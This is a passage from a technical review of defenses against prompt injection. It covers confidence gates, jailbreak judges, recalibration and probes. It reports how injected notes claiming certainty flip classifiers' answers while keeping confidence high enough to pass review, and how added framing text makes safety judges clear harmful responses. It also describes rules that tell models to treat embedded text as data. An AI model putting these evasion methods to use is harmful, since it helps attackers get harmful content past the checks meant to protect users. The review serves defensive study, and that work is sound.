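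Obadinma and Zhu also tested other researchers' jailbreak defenses on natural-sounding phrases that an automatic search had found to lower confidence when added to the system prompt. These phrases lowered average confidence by 3.4 points for Llama-3-8B and 6.7 points for GPT-3.5.

- Paraphrasing the input did little to restore the original confidence. With Llama-3-8B, it also changed the stated confidence on 34–92% of questions that nobody had tampered with.
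- SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to copies of the input and combines the results, had the same problem and changed the confidence on 72–100% of untouched questions.
- A filter for improbable text and the scanning tool LLM-Guard mostly let the altered inputs through.

The defense's side effects on questions the attacker didn't alter could matter as much as its failure to stop the attack. Adding paraphrasing to a judge changes the scores of ordinary mail, so the developer no longer knows the false positive rate at the old threshold.

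The study includes a limited comparison with token probabilities. For Llama-3-8B, the researchers computed the probability of the chosen answer letter, normalized over the options, and found that it matched the written confidence less closely after an attack. A growing gap between the two could be a warning sign, but the researchers didn't test this, and a gap alone doesn't show which score changed for the wrong reason.

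None of these experiments involved deciding whether a text was an attack, and the models are now old. Newer models may be better at ignoring instructions in the text they assess. The figures suggest that written confidence changes more readily in response to instructions than to the content of the input, which is a weakness when that confidence is used to decide whether to trust a stranger's email.

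### The same harm in a different presentation

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested whether changing how harmful text is presented changes a judge's verdict. The judges classified models' responses to harmful requests as harmful or not. Researchers need these verdicts to count successful jailbreaks. The test used 596 responses from the HarmBench benchmark, each labeled by three people, and Gao took the majority label as correct.

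One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for this task. The other three were small general models given a short prompt. Gao then added harmless text around responses that each judge had correctly flagged, using four kinds of framing and leaving the harmful part unchanged. The last column shows how often at least one framing changed the verdict to harmless.

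| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Verdict changed by framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 90.1% | 3.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 81.0% | 64.8% | 77.2% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 94.0% | 17.4% | 62.1% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 88.9% | 5.9% | 57.1% | 100% |

The prompted judges missed many harmful responses even without the framings. Phi-3.5-mini caught 65% of the harmful responses at first, but only 28% were both caught at first and still flagged under all four framings. That second figure is 3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 94% for the classifier. Much of the effect came from one framing, a single added sentence that changed between 39% and 88% of the prompted judges' verdicts.

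The comparison probably favors the classifier, because HarmBench created this dataset to validate it. Gao also didn't tune the judges' prompts, and a better prompt might have raised their recall considerably. The Qwen2.5-3B result is based on only 16 responses, and the Qwen2.5-7B result on 47. All three prompted judges are small, so large commercial judges could be much more robust.

The study measured agreement with human labels and reported no ECE, although its subtitle includes the word "calibration". Its judges also didn't state their confidence. If a judge stated about 90% confidence, as most models do, each verdict it changed to "harmless" would be a high-confidence miss.

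Two people checked a sample of 80 responses whose verdicts had changed, and all 80 still contained the harmful content. They disagreed at first about five, and in two of those cases the added text had misled one of them in the same way as the judges. Sending doubtful emails to a human reviewer therefore doesn't fully solve the problem, especially if the reviewer has a long queue and only skims the opening lines.

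The classifier was still vulnerable when Gao used its published weights to search for text to add, which changed 21 of 30 confident, correct verdicts. Other dedicated detectors can fail even when the attacker has no access to their weights. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) found, for each of five guard models, a form of added text that made the guard clear at least 93% of the harmful items it had flagged.

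## Can injected text raise the token probability of a wrong verdict?

Injected text can raise the token probability of a wrong verdict. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, added short notes to news articles and measured five models' confidence in the wrong topics they then chose. When a note only named a wrong topic, the wrong answers it caused on GPT-6 Luna had a median probability of 0.68. When the note also claimed that the topic was certain, the median rose to 0.96, and 99% of the wrong answers passed a confidence gate.

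The result matters for attack detectors that hand low-confidence cases to a stronger model or a person. *Typed Decision Models*, which reviews the first 28 papers on these models, found that developers often use confidence this way. An email detector that does so relies on attacks making the model less certain when they change its verdict.

### Setting the threshold on clean inputs

Three of the five systems are general language models, and the other two, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Jev 1.14, are typed decision models. Yao and colleagues called GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's Decisions API but counted it as a language model because OpenAI also offers it for writing text. Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash answered with an option letter, and the researchers computed their probabilities from the five most likely tokens. The systems sorted news articles into four topics and labeled movie review sentences from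 SST-2 as positive or negative.

For each input, the researchers chose a wrong label as the attacker's target. They counted an answer as altered if the injected text changed it to this target. The gate could use only the model's probabilities.

To set the threshold, the researchers took n clean inputs, meaning inputs with no injected text, and scored each answer by one minus its certainty. They sorted the scores from smallest to largest and used the score in position

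⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the target false alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 clean inputs and a target of 5%, this is 101 × 0.95 = 95.95, so the threshold is the 96th smallest score. The gate sends a new answer to review if its score is higher than that.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains why the rule works for any model, however poor its probabilities. If a new clean input comes from the same source as the other 100, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 101 positions in the combined order. Only the last five positions trigger the gate, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5/101, or 4.95%. The guarantee does not limit the rate of missed attacks.

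The 5% is also an average over the sets of clean inputs a developer might have collected. The false alarm rate varies from set to set around the target, with a variance of about α(1 − α)/(n + 2) for a target rate α and n clean inputs, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). The standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points with 100 clean inputs and 1.0 with 500. One developer's gate might flag 3% of clean mail and another's 7%, although both followed the same rule.

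The share of missed attacks varies much more. Yao and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 of GPT-6 Luna's 500 clean answers and reset the threshold, the lowest certainty that passes, each time. In 95% of the draws, the threshold was between 0.65 and 0.84, and between 24% and 64% of the altered answers passed. A developer with only 100 clean emails can't tell where in that range their gate falls.

### A good ranking and a leaky gate

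On average, low certainty is a good sign of an altered answer. The researchers sent 200 news articles to each of five models, both clean and with 15 different injected texts. Low certainty distinguished altered answers from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.92 or 0.93 on every model. Part of that result came from some articles being easier to attack than others. When the researchers compared altered answers only with clean answers to the same articles, the AUROC was 0.86 to 0.90 on four models and 0.70 on Jev.

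A gate set for 5% false alarms missed many altered answers. When the injected text was a plain note naming a wrong topic, the gate missed 54–73% of the altered answers across the three language models, with the threshold set on 100 clean articles. In a second run, with 500 clean articles and a new set of test articles, it missed 36–54%. In the first run, the note changed GPT-6 Luna's answer on 114 of 189 articles, and the gate missed 76 of those changes (67%). Thus 40% of all the attacks both changed the answer and escaped review.

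The gate misses so many altered answers because the model is nearly certain of most clean ones. If the gate may flag only 5% of clean answers, its threshold has to fall among the few with lower confidence, and many altered answers have higher confidence than those. Suppose a model gives 1,000 clean answers and each of two notes produces 100 altered ones.

| Certainty | Clean answers | Altered answers, plain note | Altered answers, note that claims certainty |
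|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 170 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The rule sets the threshold at the 951st clean score, a certainty of 0.75. The gate therefore reviews every answer below 0.75, including 40 clean answers (4%) and 40 of the answers altered by the plain note. The other 60 altered answers pass. The AUROC is still 0.92 because those 60 are less certain than 870 of the 1,000 clean answers. To catch them, the gate would have to review every answer up to 0.80, including 13% of the clean answers.

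In the last column, where an attacker can raise the certainty, all 100 altered answers pass, although the AUROC is still 0.70. Catching them would mean reviewing 30% of the clean answers.

In one similar real case, GPT-6 Luna classified a sports article as world news with a probability of 0.73. Its gate reviewed only answers below 0.62, so this error was not reviewed.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) found the same gap in privacy attacks that try to tell whether a model trained on a particular record. One standard attack was right 60% of the time, but at false positive rates below 20% it did no better than chance.

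Allowing more reviews helps somewhat. With a target of 10% false alarms, the gate in the larger run missed 22–35% of the answers that the plain note altered. Replacing certainty with the gap between the top two probabilities, or with the entropy of all of them, hardly helped, and most results were within a few percentage points of those for certainty.

### When the text claims certainty

The table shows results from the larger run, with thresholds set for 5% false alarms. "Changed" is the share of articles on which the note produced the attacker's label, and "missed" is the share of those changed answers that passed the gate.

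| Model | Plain note: changed | Missed | AUROC | Note that claims certainty: changed | Missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 65% | 36% | 0.90 | 100% | 95% | 0.74 |
| Kimi-K3 | 31% | 54% | 0.92 | 100% | 100% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 30% | 53% | 0.90 | 100% | 99% | 0.65 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 1% | 2 of 2 | – | 75% | 77% | 0.86 |
| Jev 1.14 | 10% | 67.5% | 0.91 | 16% | 59% | 0.92 |

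With the claim of certainty, the note changed the language models' answers on practically every article, and the gate missed 95–100% of the altered answers. Even on articles where both notes changed the answer, the missed share was 27 to 46 percentage points higher with the claim. Part of the overall rise could also have come from the articles where only the note with the claim changed the answer, if the model happened to be more certain about those.

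At this threshold, the gate was no better than random checks. On GPT-6 Luna, it sent 5.5% of the clean answers to review and 4.7% of the altered ones. A developer who looked only at the AUROC of 0.74 would expect much better performance. Even with the target false-alarm rate doubled to 10%, the gate missed 86–100% of the altered answers.

The attacker needs little knowledge to do this. Yao and colleagues wrote the text by hand, without querying any model or knowing the threshold. Weaker claims of certainty also worked, with missed shares of 67–94% on the language models. They also simulated an attacker who could query the models and search for a better text. On the language models, 98–100% of those attacks worked and escaped review, which was hardly an improvement because the handwritten text already succeeded so often.

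Movie-review classification is the closer match to attack detection because it has only two labels. On this task, the gate missed 98–100% of the altered answers when the injected text expressed certainty. On GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-Flash, even the ranking was close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.51.

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *One Word Opens the Gate*, similarly found that when an attack reversed guardrail decisions, their margin, or distance from a probability of one half, stayed about the same (0.151 compared with 0.149 before).

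The probabilities for Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash are incomplete, because any option missing from the five returned tokens got a probability of almost zero. In the first news run, 43% of Kimi-K3's clean answers showed only one option, so their certainty was almost exactly 1. This is the problem with short token lists described earlier, but it doesn't explain the result. When the researchers assigned the missing probability to let the fewest altered answers through, the same answers passed for the note that claimed certainty, and the missed share for the other notes changed by at most 5 percentage points.

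### Second opinions, warnings and rules

Checking the answer with a second language model gave almost no protection. When one of the three models followed the note that claimed certainty, each of the others chose the same wrong topic in 99–100% of cases. Models share many errors even without an attack, but here one piece of text pushes them all toward the same label. Asking the same model again with the question reworded and the options reordered also failed, because it repeated the attacker's label every time.

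Jev was a more useful second opinion because the note rarely changed its answers. A gate that sent both low-certainty answers and disagreements with Jev to review let through only 22 of 192 altered answers on Kimi-K3 and 23 of 193 on Qwen3.8-Flash. It couldn't work for GPT-6 Luna at the same false alarm rate, because Luna and Jev disagreed on 6% of clean articles, which alone exceeded the 5% limit.

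The researchers then changed the prompt. A brief warning told the model that the article was untrusted and not to follow instructions in it. A longer set of rules, used with markers around the article, told the model to treat everything between the markers as data, including any statement about the right topic. The table shows how often the note that claimed certainty still changed the answer across 300 articles.

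| Model | No instruction | Brief warning | Rules and markers | Position of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 99% | 33% | After the question |
| GPT-6 Luna | – | – | 3% | System message |
| Kimi-K3 | 100% | 100% | 2% | System message |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 100% | 99% | 2% | System message |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 76% | 0% | 0% | After the question |
| Jev 1.14 | 15% | 9% | 3% | After the question |

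The warning reduced the plain note's success rate on the language models by 13 to 22 percentage points but hardly affected the note that claimed certainty. The rules worked much better and had little effect on accuracy on clean articles, which differed by at most one percentage point between the prompts.

The position of the rules made a large difference on GPT-6 Luna. With identically worded rules, injected text changed 33% of answers when the rules followed the question and 3% when they were in the system message, the part of a request meant for the developer's instructions. This fell to 1% when the system message also described the model's task. The gap was wider for a text written to get around the markers, which changed 89% of answers when the rules followed the question and at most 4% when they were in a system message. Developers who move rules after testing them should therefore test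 them again.

The rules act before the model answers, so unlike a gate, they don't depend on altered answers looking uncertain. The gate is a poor backup when the rules fail. When the rules came after GPT-6 Luna's question, 72% of the answers that the note still altered passed the gate.

This is good evidence that separating instructions from data helps, but it doesn't show that the separation would withstand a determined attacker. The researchers tried only three handwritten texts against the markers, on 100 articles each. They tested the defenses only on news and compared positions on only one model. They didn't test the rules and the markers separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

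### Are typed decision models safer?

The notes changed the two typed decision models' answers less often than the language models' answers, but the effect varied by model and dataset. On news, adding a claim of certainty to the note raised the share of changed answers from 1% to 75% for Microsoft-Decision-1, but only from 10% to 16% for Jev. On movie reviews, the plain note changed 43–44% of Jev's answers, and adding the claim slightly lowered that share. Microsoft's model never followed the plain note on reviews, but followed the note with the claim 54–58% of the time.

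The gate was more useful on movie reviews too, missing between 8% and 59% of these models' altered answers when the text claimed certainty. The lowest miss rate, 8% for Microsoft-Decision-1, makes the gate look better than it was, because that model's gate also flagged 12% of clean sentences, more than twice its target.

An attacker who can query the model gains much more against Microsoft-Decision-1 and Jev than against the language models. The automated search found texts that changed 95% of the answers on Microsoft-Decision-1 and 78% on Jev. With the gate in place, 83% of the attacks on Microsoft-Decision-1 and 45% of those on Jev still worked without being sent for review.

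It is hard to tell whether the typed design caused the lower rates, because the five systems also differ in their underlying models, prompts and ways of returning probabilities. GPT-6 Luna was among the easiest to alter even though it returned its answers through a typed interface.

In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) got much worse results with typed answers. They tested Microsoft-Decision-1, Jev 1.14, the older Jev 1.13 and GPT-6 Luna's Decisions API on 1,440 synthetic web pages. Each page contained a small arithmetic problem, buttons for the possible answers, and a comment stating either a wrong answer or a wrong reading of the numbers.

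The models were right on 91.0% of clean pages on average, but on 81.2% of pages at least one of the two comments made them choose the attacker's answer. ECE, which here compares certainty with accuracy, rose from 2.6% on clean pages to 36.7% when the comment asserted the wrong answer and 36.1% when it misdescribed the numbers. The type of comment mattered a lot for some models. Jev 1.14 chose the attacker's answer on 19% of pages when the comment asserted it and on 71% when the comment misdescribed the numbers. Jev's good results in the news test may therefore depend on the kind of text that Yao and colleagues used.

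A stricter certainty threshold could make accepted answers less reliable when a page contains injected text. Raising the minimum certainty from 0.8 to 0.95 reduced the error rate among Jev 1.13's accepted answers from 0.7% to 0.2% on clean pages, but increased it from 75% to 96% on pages with a wrong answer in the comment. When the model stayed correct despite the comment, it usually became less certain, so the stricter threshold removed 91% of the accepted correct answers but only a third of the wrong ones.

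GPT-6 Luna was more accurate on attacked pages when it reasoned briefly before answering. In a subset of 48 problems, each with both kinds of comment, it was right on 29% of these pages through the Decisions API and 83% with reasoning. With a prompt to weigh the comment cautiously, the figures were 39% and 96%. The reasoning averaged fewer than 30 tokens, but the mean response time under the cautious prompt rose from 0.29 to 1.94 seconds. Only part of the gain came from reasoning, because when the model wrote an answer without reasoning, it was already right on 54% of the attacked pages, and on 69% with the cautious prompt.

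This complicates the earlier finding by Chegini and colleagues that reasoning lowers a judge's recall at a 1% false positive rate. Reasoning might make the verdict harder to alter but its token probability less useful for a strict threshold. Neither study measured both effects, and Yao and colleagues ran Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash with reasoning turned off.

### From topics to attack verdicts

Topic and sentiment labels are only proxies for attack verdicts. A note about an article's topic distracts a news classifier, but the same kind of note is evidence of an attack to an attack detector, so a good judge should give the input a higher attack score. The share of altered verdicts could therefore be much lower than 99%, although the one judge Biswas tested in *Confidently Wrong* missed more attacks with added text.

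The threshold would also be different for email because it depends on how the model's certainty varies over clean inputs. A judge that is almost certain about nearly all ordinary mail can use a stricter gate without more false alarms. Qwen3.8-Flash was similarly certain in the first movie review run, where the gate flagged everything below 0.94 for review and missed only 26% of the answers altered by the plain note. It still missed 98% when the injected text claimed certainty. Language could also matter. Yao and colleagues tested only English, and they cite separate work of theirs in which a single threshold passed English requests more often than the same requests in other languages.

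A gate would work poorly on real attack verdicts even if nobody tried to raise the judge's certainty, and not only with small classifiers such as Prompt Guard 2. In the large comparison by Lan and colleagues, the attacks that the GPT-5.5 judge missed at a cutoff of 0.5 had an average attack score of 0.06, and those that Jev missed averaged 0.16.

The GPT-5.5 judge wrote its probabilities, while Yao and colleagues didn't ask any model to write a confidence number. Injected text can clearly change both kinds of score, since McCauley and Schulz lowered a written one. But the experiments used different models, tasks and attacks, so they don't show which score is harder to manipulate. Comparing them would require a judge that returns both scores for the same emails, with each threshold set on the same clean mail.

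## Can recalibration or a separate estimator repair the confidence?

Recalibration can make a detector's scores less extreme, but it can't distinguish a missed attack from harmless mail with the same score. A separate estimator might, because it can use information the score leaves out, such as the detector's internal activations or a second model's reading of the email. The estimators tried so far find many errors, but apparently nobody has tested them against an attacker who writes emails to evade them.

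### Dividing the logits by a constant

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. It takes the usual attack score, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is the logit gap between "attack" and "harmless", and replaces it with

p = σ(z / T),

where T is the positive constant that gives the lowest log loss on held-out labeled emails. A T above 1 pulls every score toward 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes scores toward 0 and 1.

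Dividing z by T raises the odds, p / (1 − p), to the power 1/T, because the odds equal e^z. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. With T = 2, the odds become √99, or 9.95 to 1, and the score becomes 9.95 / 10.95 = 0.91. A missed attack with a score of 0.01 has odds of 1 to 99, which become 1 to 9.95, so its score rises to 0.09.

At a cutoff of 0.5, the attack still passes, because a score is above 0.5 exactly when z is positive, and dividing z by a positive number doesn't change its sign. The division also doesn't change which of two emails has the larger z, so a newsletter that scored 0.01 also moves to 0.09. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that AUROC stays the same under any strictly increasing map of the scores.

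Decisions do change if the developer leaves a threshold such as 0.7 unchanged. With T = 2, an email needs an original score of about 0.845 to reach 0.7. A confidence gate set at 0.7 catches more of the doubtful mail, because it now reviews original scores between about 0.155 and 0.845 instead of 0.3 to 0.7. The attack that scored 0.01 still passes, with a confidence of 0.91. The gate would review it only if T were above 5.4, and would then also review every other email that had scored between 0.01 and 0.99.

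With three or more options, temperature scaling can reverse the verdict if it is applied before the attack options are merged, but not if it is applied after. Suppose a detector gives 0.48 to "harmless" and 0.26 each to "prompt injection" and "jailbreak", for a merged attack score of 0.52. Applying T = 0.5 to the three options before merging lowers the attack score to 0.37, which changes the verdict from attack to harmless.

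### Shifting and bending the scores

Platt scaling adds a shift b, giving p = σ(az + b). Temperature scaling is the special case where a = 1/T and b = 0. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, the shift moves the decision boundary, so Platt scaling can change verdicts at 0.5. With a = 0.5 and b = 3, the missed attack at 0.01 rises to 0.67. So does the newsletter at 0.01, and everything else that originally scored above 0.0025 also ends up above 0.5. The developer could have got the same verdicts by lowering the threshold on the original scores to 0.0025.

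Isotonic regression fits any curve that never goes down, without assuming a formula. Suppose six emails, from lowest score to highest, turn out to be harmless, harmless, attack, harmless, attack and attack. The third and fourth are out of order, so the method gives both their average, 0.5, and the six probabilities of attack become 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. An attack and a harmless email are now tied, and high scorers are treated as certain attacks on the evidence of two examples. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves order but is more prone to overfitting.

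A strictly increasing map changes a score's threshold values but not the classifications they can produce, so testing every threshold on the original score also covers every such map. *PIDS-Bench* tested every threshold for three injection detectors, training each neural one five times. No threshold gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of at most 10% on harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. At the most favorable thresholds, the detectors flagged 23–28% of those prompts on average. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression could have made the detectors' probabilities better calibrated, but the false alarms would have remained.

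A more flexible recalibration map may help when the new data resemble the data it was fitted on. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found Platt scaling and isotonic regression about equally good and temperature scaling generally ineffective. The ranking changes when the map is applied to a different task.

### Carrying a map to a new domain

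Afrin and Shihab tested this with 13 judges: eight small open models, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each judge read a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and wrote a number from 0 to 1 for how correct the model's answer was. The questions came from eight domains, including mathematics, code and summarization, with 40 items in each. They fitted a map on 24 items from one domain and tested it on 24 from another. They ran 1,176 of these transfers, including repeats with answers from a second model. They called a transfer harmful if it made the Brier score worse than using no map.

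The table shows the 448 main transfers, which used the eight small judges.

| Map | Mean change in Brier score | ECE | Harmful transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.393 | – |
| Temperature, one other domain | −0.147 | 0.281 | 13% |
| Platt, one other domain | −0.052 | 0.371 | 34% |
| Isotonic, one other domain | −0.078 | 0.349 | 33% |
| Temperature, seven other domains pooled | −0.163 | 0.271 | 17% |
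| Temperature, 16 items from the new domain | −0.171 | 0.254 | 9% |
| Platt, 16 items from the new domain | −0.136 | 0.257 | 12% |

Temperature scaling transferred best, probably because it fits only one parameter. Platt scaling also fits a shift, which partly reflects how often answers were right in the old domain, and that rate can be different in the new one. In a fifth of the fits, the Platt slope was almost zero, so every answer got nearly the same confidence.

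Even the best map was only slightly better than always answering 0.5. It lowered the mean Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243, and always answering 0.5 would get 0.25. These judges were so overconfident that making them less certain about everything helped. When the raw scores were better, a map borrowed from another domain could make them worse. For the four larger open judges, Platt scaling from another domain was harmful in 55% of transfers. It also made Claude Sonnet 4.5 worse on average, while a Platt map fitted on 16 items from the new domain improved it with no harmful transfers.

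The accuracy gap, the difference between a judge's accuracy in the old domain and the new one, was a poor predictor of Platt scaling's effect. The correlation was only 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 on the second model's answers. Afrin and Shihab show why with an example in which half of all answers score 0.25, half score 0.75, and those scores are exactly right in the old domain. In one new domain, nothing changes. In another, 75% of the low-scoring answers are correct and only 25% of the high-scoring ones are. Accuracy is 50% in all three domains, so the gap is zero for both new ones, but the calibration error is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Attacks that score low because someone wrote them to look harmless could produce something like the second case.

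Unlabeled emails aren't enough to tell whether a recalibrated probability is accurate. If every new email gets the same score, the share of attacks among them could be 25% or 75%, and any single probability is off by at least 0.25 in one of those cases. A judge's raw Brier score on a few labeled items from the new domain was the most reliable predictor of its error after recalibration, but fitting a temperature on those labels seems a better use of them.

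Sixteen labels are less useful for email. If one message in a thousand is an attack, sixteen random messages have a 98% chance of containing none, so the developer has to add known attacks. A calibration map fitted on an even mix of attacks and harmless mail then has to be corrected for the actual attack rate. A calibrated 0.99 on the even mix means odds of 99 to 1. In the real mailbox, those odds are multiplied by 1/999, which gives a probability of about 9%.

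Recalibration can also make decisions worse even when it improves the probabilities. When Afrin and Shihab kept accepting answers scored 0.5 or higher, a Platt map fitted on the other domains cut the share accepted from 74% to 37% and raised the expected loss from the decisions from 0.507 to 0.728. Thresholds therefore need to be reset with each new map. The study used only written scores and ordinary answers, so it doesn't measure transfer between kinds of attack.

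### Reading the judge's hidden states

A linear probe can change the ranking because it uses more than the score. In *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), the probe estimates the probability that a verdict is right from a weighted sum of the judge's activations at the last token, in a middle layer. The researchers trained it to minimize the Brier score on 4,000 comparisons of two responses, half with an objectively correct answer and half with a human preference. The judges reasoned before giving their verdicts and were instructed to express any uncertainty as they reasoned, so the probe could draw on their hedging language.

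The table gives the mean ECE, calculated from the paper's results, for the six judges with standard (dense) architectures. Sampling agreement uses ten answers at a temperature of 0.7. The first two datasets resemble the training data, and the last two are new.

| Dataset | Probe | Verbalized confidence | Sampling agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 0.042 | 0.134 | 0.176 |
| PPE Preference | 0.066 | 0.164 | 0.174 |
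| JudgeBench | 0.085 | 0.162 | 0.217 |
| RewardBench | 0.129 | 0.040 | 0.087 |

The probe was much better on three datasets but worst on RewardBench, the easiest. Judges are usually right on RewardBench, so their usual high confidence roughly matches their accuracy, while the probe is too cautious. Radharapu and colleagues suggest that caution is an advantage where mistakes have serious consequences. In an email filter that sends low-confidence verdicts to human review, it would also put more harmless mail in the review queue.

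The probe needs one run of the judge, so it takes about a tenth of the compute of drawing ten samples. It also needs access to the hidden states, so it can't be used with most hosted models, and it may need retraining whenever the judge changes.

The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because it learned from 4,000 labels and the researchers don't appear to have used those labels to recalibrate the other scores. Doing so might have closed much of the ECE gap. The ranking results are closer, and recalibrating with an increasing map could not change them. On JudgeBench, the probe's AUROC for separating right verdicts from wrong ones ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across seven judges, on average only about 0.01 above verbalized confidence. The probe therefore mostly improved calibration, while a gate depends more on ranking.

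Later studies also find useful signals inside judges. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports that trained probes beat the judges' stated verdicts on all eight of its benchmarks, including one built from deliberately misleading answers. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) used probes to predict when a judge would change its verdict if the answers appeared in a different order. Both studies used fixed test sets, and no published study seems to have tested a probe of a judge's confidence against an attacker. In the nearest evidence, *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) found that a probe for high-stakes situations was rather sensitive to attack, despite a mean AUROC of 0.91 on unfamiliar datasets. A judge's activations also depend on the email, so whatever misleads the verdict can also affect the probe.

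### A second model that checks the verdict

Many commercial detectors return only a verdict, which leaves nothing to recalibrate or probe. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) trains a separate model that takes the input and the detector's verdict and estimates whether the verdict is right. The Microsoft researchers designed it for services whose privacy rules stop staff from reading customers' inputs.

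The tests of the estimator used 13 datasets of attacks and harmless text, including BIPIA and LLMail-Inject. Each dataset was held out in turn, and the estimator learned only from the other twelve. Three open guard models supplied the verdicts. One type of estimator was GPT-5.4 with ten labeled examples in its prompt. Another was a smaller fine-tuned model, and Phi-4 was the best of these. The baseline was to trust every verdict, so its accuracy equaled the guard model's. All figures are averages over the datasets.

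| Guard model | Guard's accuracy | GPT-5.4 estimator, best prompt | Phi-4 estimator | Phi-4 AUROC | Phi-4 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 73% | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 76% | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 69% | 83% | 76% | 0.78 | 0.21 |

These are real gains on unfamiliar datasets, and they probably extend to many missed attacks, since the guard models missed 46–59% of attacks and wrongly flagged only 6–10% of harmless inputs. But the gains were uneven. The GPT-5.4 estimators brought no improvement for Granite Guardian on LLMail-Inject, the dataset closest to the supplier's email.

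Trusting every verdict is also a weak baseline. With only two possible verdicts, knowing that "harmless" is wrong means knowing that the input is an attack, so estimating correctness is the same problem as detecting attacks. GPT-5.4 may be a better detector than the guard models. Faulkner and colleagues don't report how well GPT-5.4 does when asked directly whether the input is an attack, so it isn't clear that seeing the first verdict helps.

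Except for GPT-5.4, which returned only a verdict, the estimators gave poorly calibrated probabilities, with a gap of at least 20 points between confidence and accuracy. The paper describes fitting temperature, Platt and isotonic maps but gives results only for the raw scores. The ranking was more useful, but even with the best ranking for each guard model, only 24–36% of verdicts could be accepted while keeping errors among them to 10%. The rest had to be decided another way. A network that needs little compute and reads embeddings (numerical summaries of the text) ranked verdicts about as well as the fine-tuned models in several cases. When its input was limited to a scrambled binary version of the embeddings, for stricter privacy, fewer than 2% of verdicts could be accepted at the same error rate for two of the guard models.

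Faulkner and colleagues recommend using the estimator to choose which verdicts to review rather than to estimate a detector's accuracy. They tested existing attacks, none adapted to the estimator. The GPT-5.4 version reads the email, so it would need the same rules for separating instructions from data as any other judge.

### Accepting confident verdicts

The simplest option is to trust the first judge's confidence and get a second opinion only when that confidence is low. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used Jev as the first judge and GPT-6 Astra, which cost 277 times as much per decision, as the second. The tasks involved choosing the better of two answers and checking facts, but not detecting attacks.

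With the certainty threshold fixed in advance at 0.9, the system sent GPT-6 31.5% of 1,610 new pairs, including 85% of the pairs Jev got wrong. The combined system was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. In a live test on two harder sets, where Jev trailed GPT-6 by 14 points, the combined system matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly but had to send it 74% of the pairs.

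This works only if a model's errors come with low certainty, and on these tasks they mostly did. Across 4,850 judgments, Jev was right 55% of the time when its certainty was below 0.6 and 98% of the time when its certainty was 1. In single calls, only 21% of its errors on RewardBench and 12% on JudgeBench came with a certainty of 0.9 or more. For GPT-6, which wrote out its probabilities as text, the figures were 41% and 25%.

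High certainty was a less reliable sign of a correct verdict when the wrong answer was the more elaborately written one. Among verdicts with a certainty of at least 0.9, Jev's error rate was 7.9% in those cases, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate. On long answers without a reference to check against, Jev's certainty averaged 0.91 and was no better than chance at identifying errors. None of these texts had been written to fool Jev. Lan and colleagues found that, on injection data, a gate had to escalate more than nine in ten inputs to a stronger judge to keep missed attacks to 1%.

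A second judge can't repair an error that it also makes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) found that three inexpensive language models repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors. GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors on JudgeBench, but in practice it receives only the cases that the gate sends on.

Recalibrating Jev didn't produce a single temperature that fit every benchmark either. The best-fitting temperature was 0.65 on RewardBench, 2.15 on JudgeBench and 4.45 on HaluEval, a test of factual accuracy. On a question with two possible answers, a temperature of 0.65 changes a score of 0.90 to 0.97, while 4.45 changes it to 0.62. On new items from the same benchmarks, the fitted temperatures improved log loss on HaluEval but worsened it on the other two.

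Li, Miao and colleagues therefore set the threshold on about 100 labeled items from the task at hand. For each item, d is 1 if the combined system is right and the second judge alone is wrong, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 otherwise. They choose the cheapest threshold for which

mean(d) − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02,

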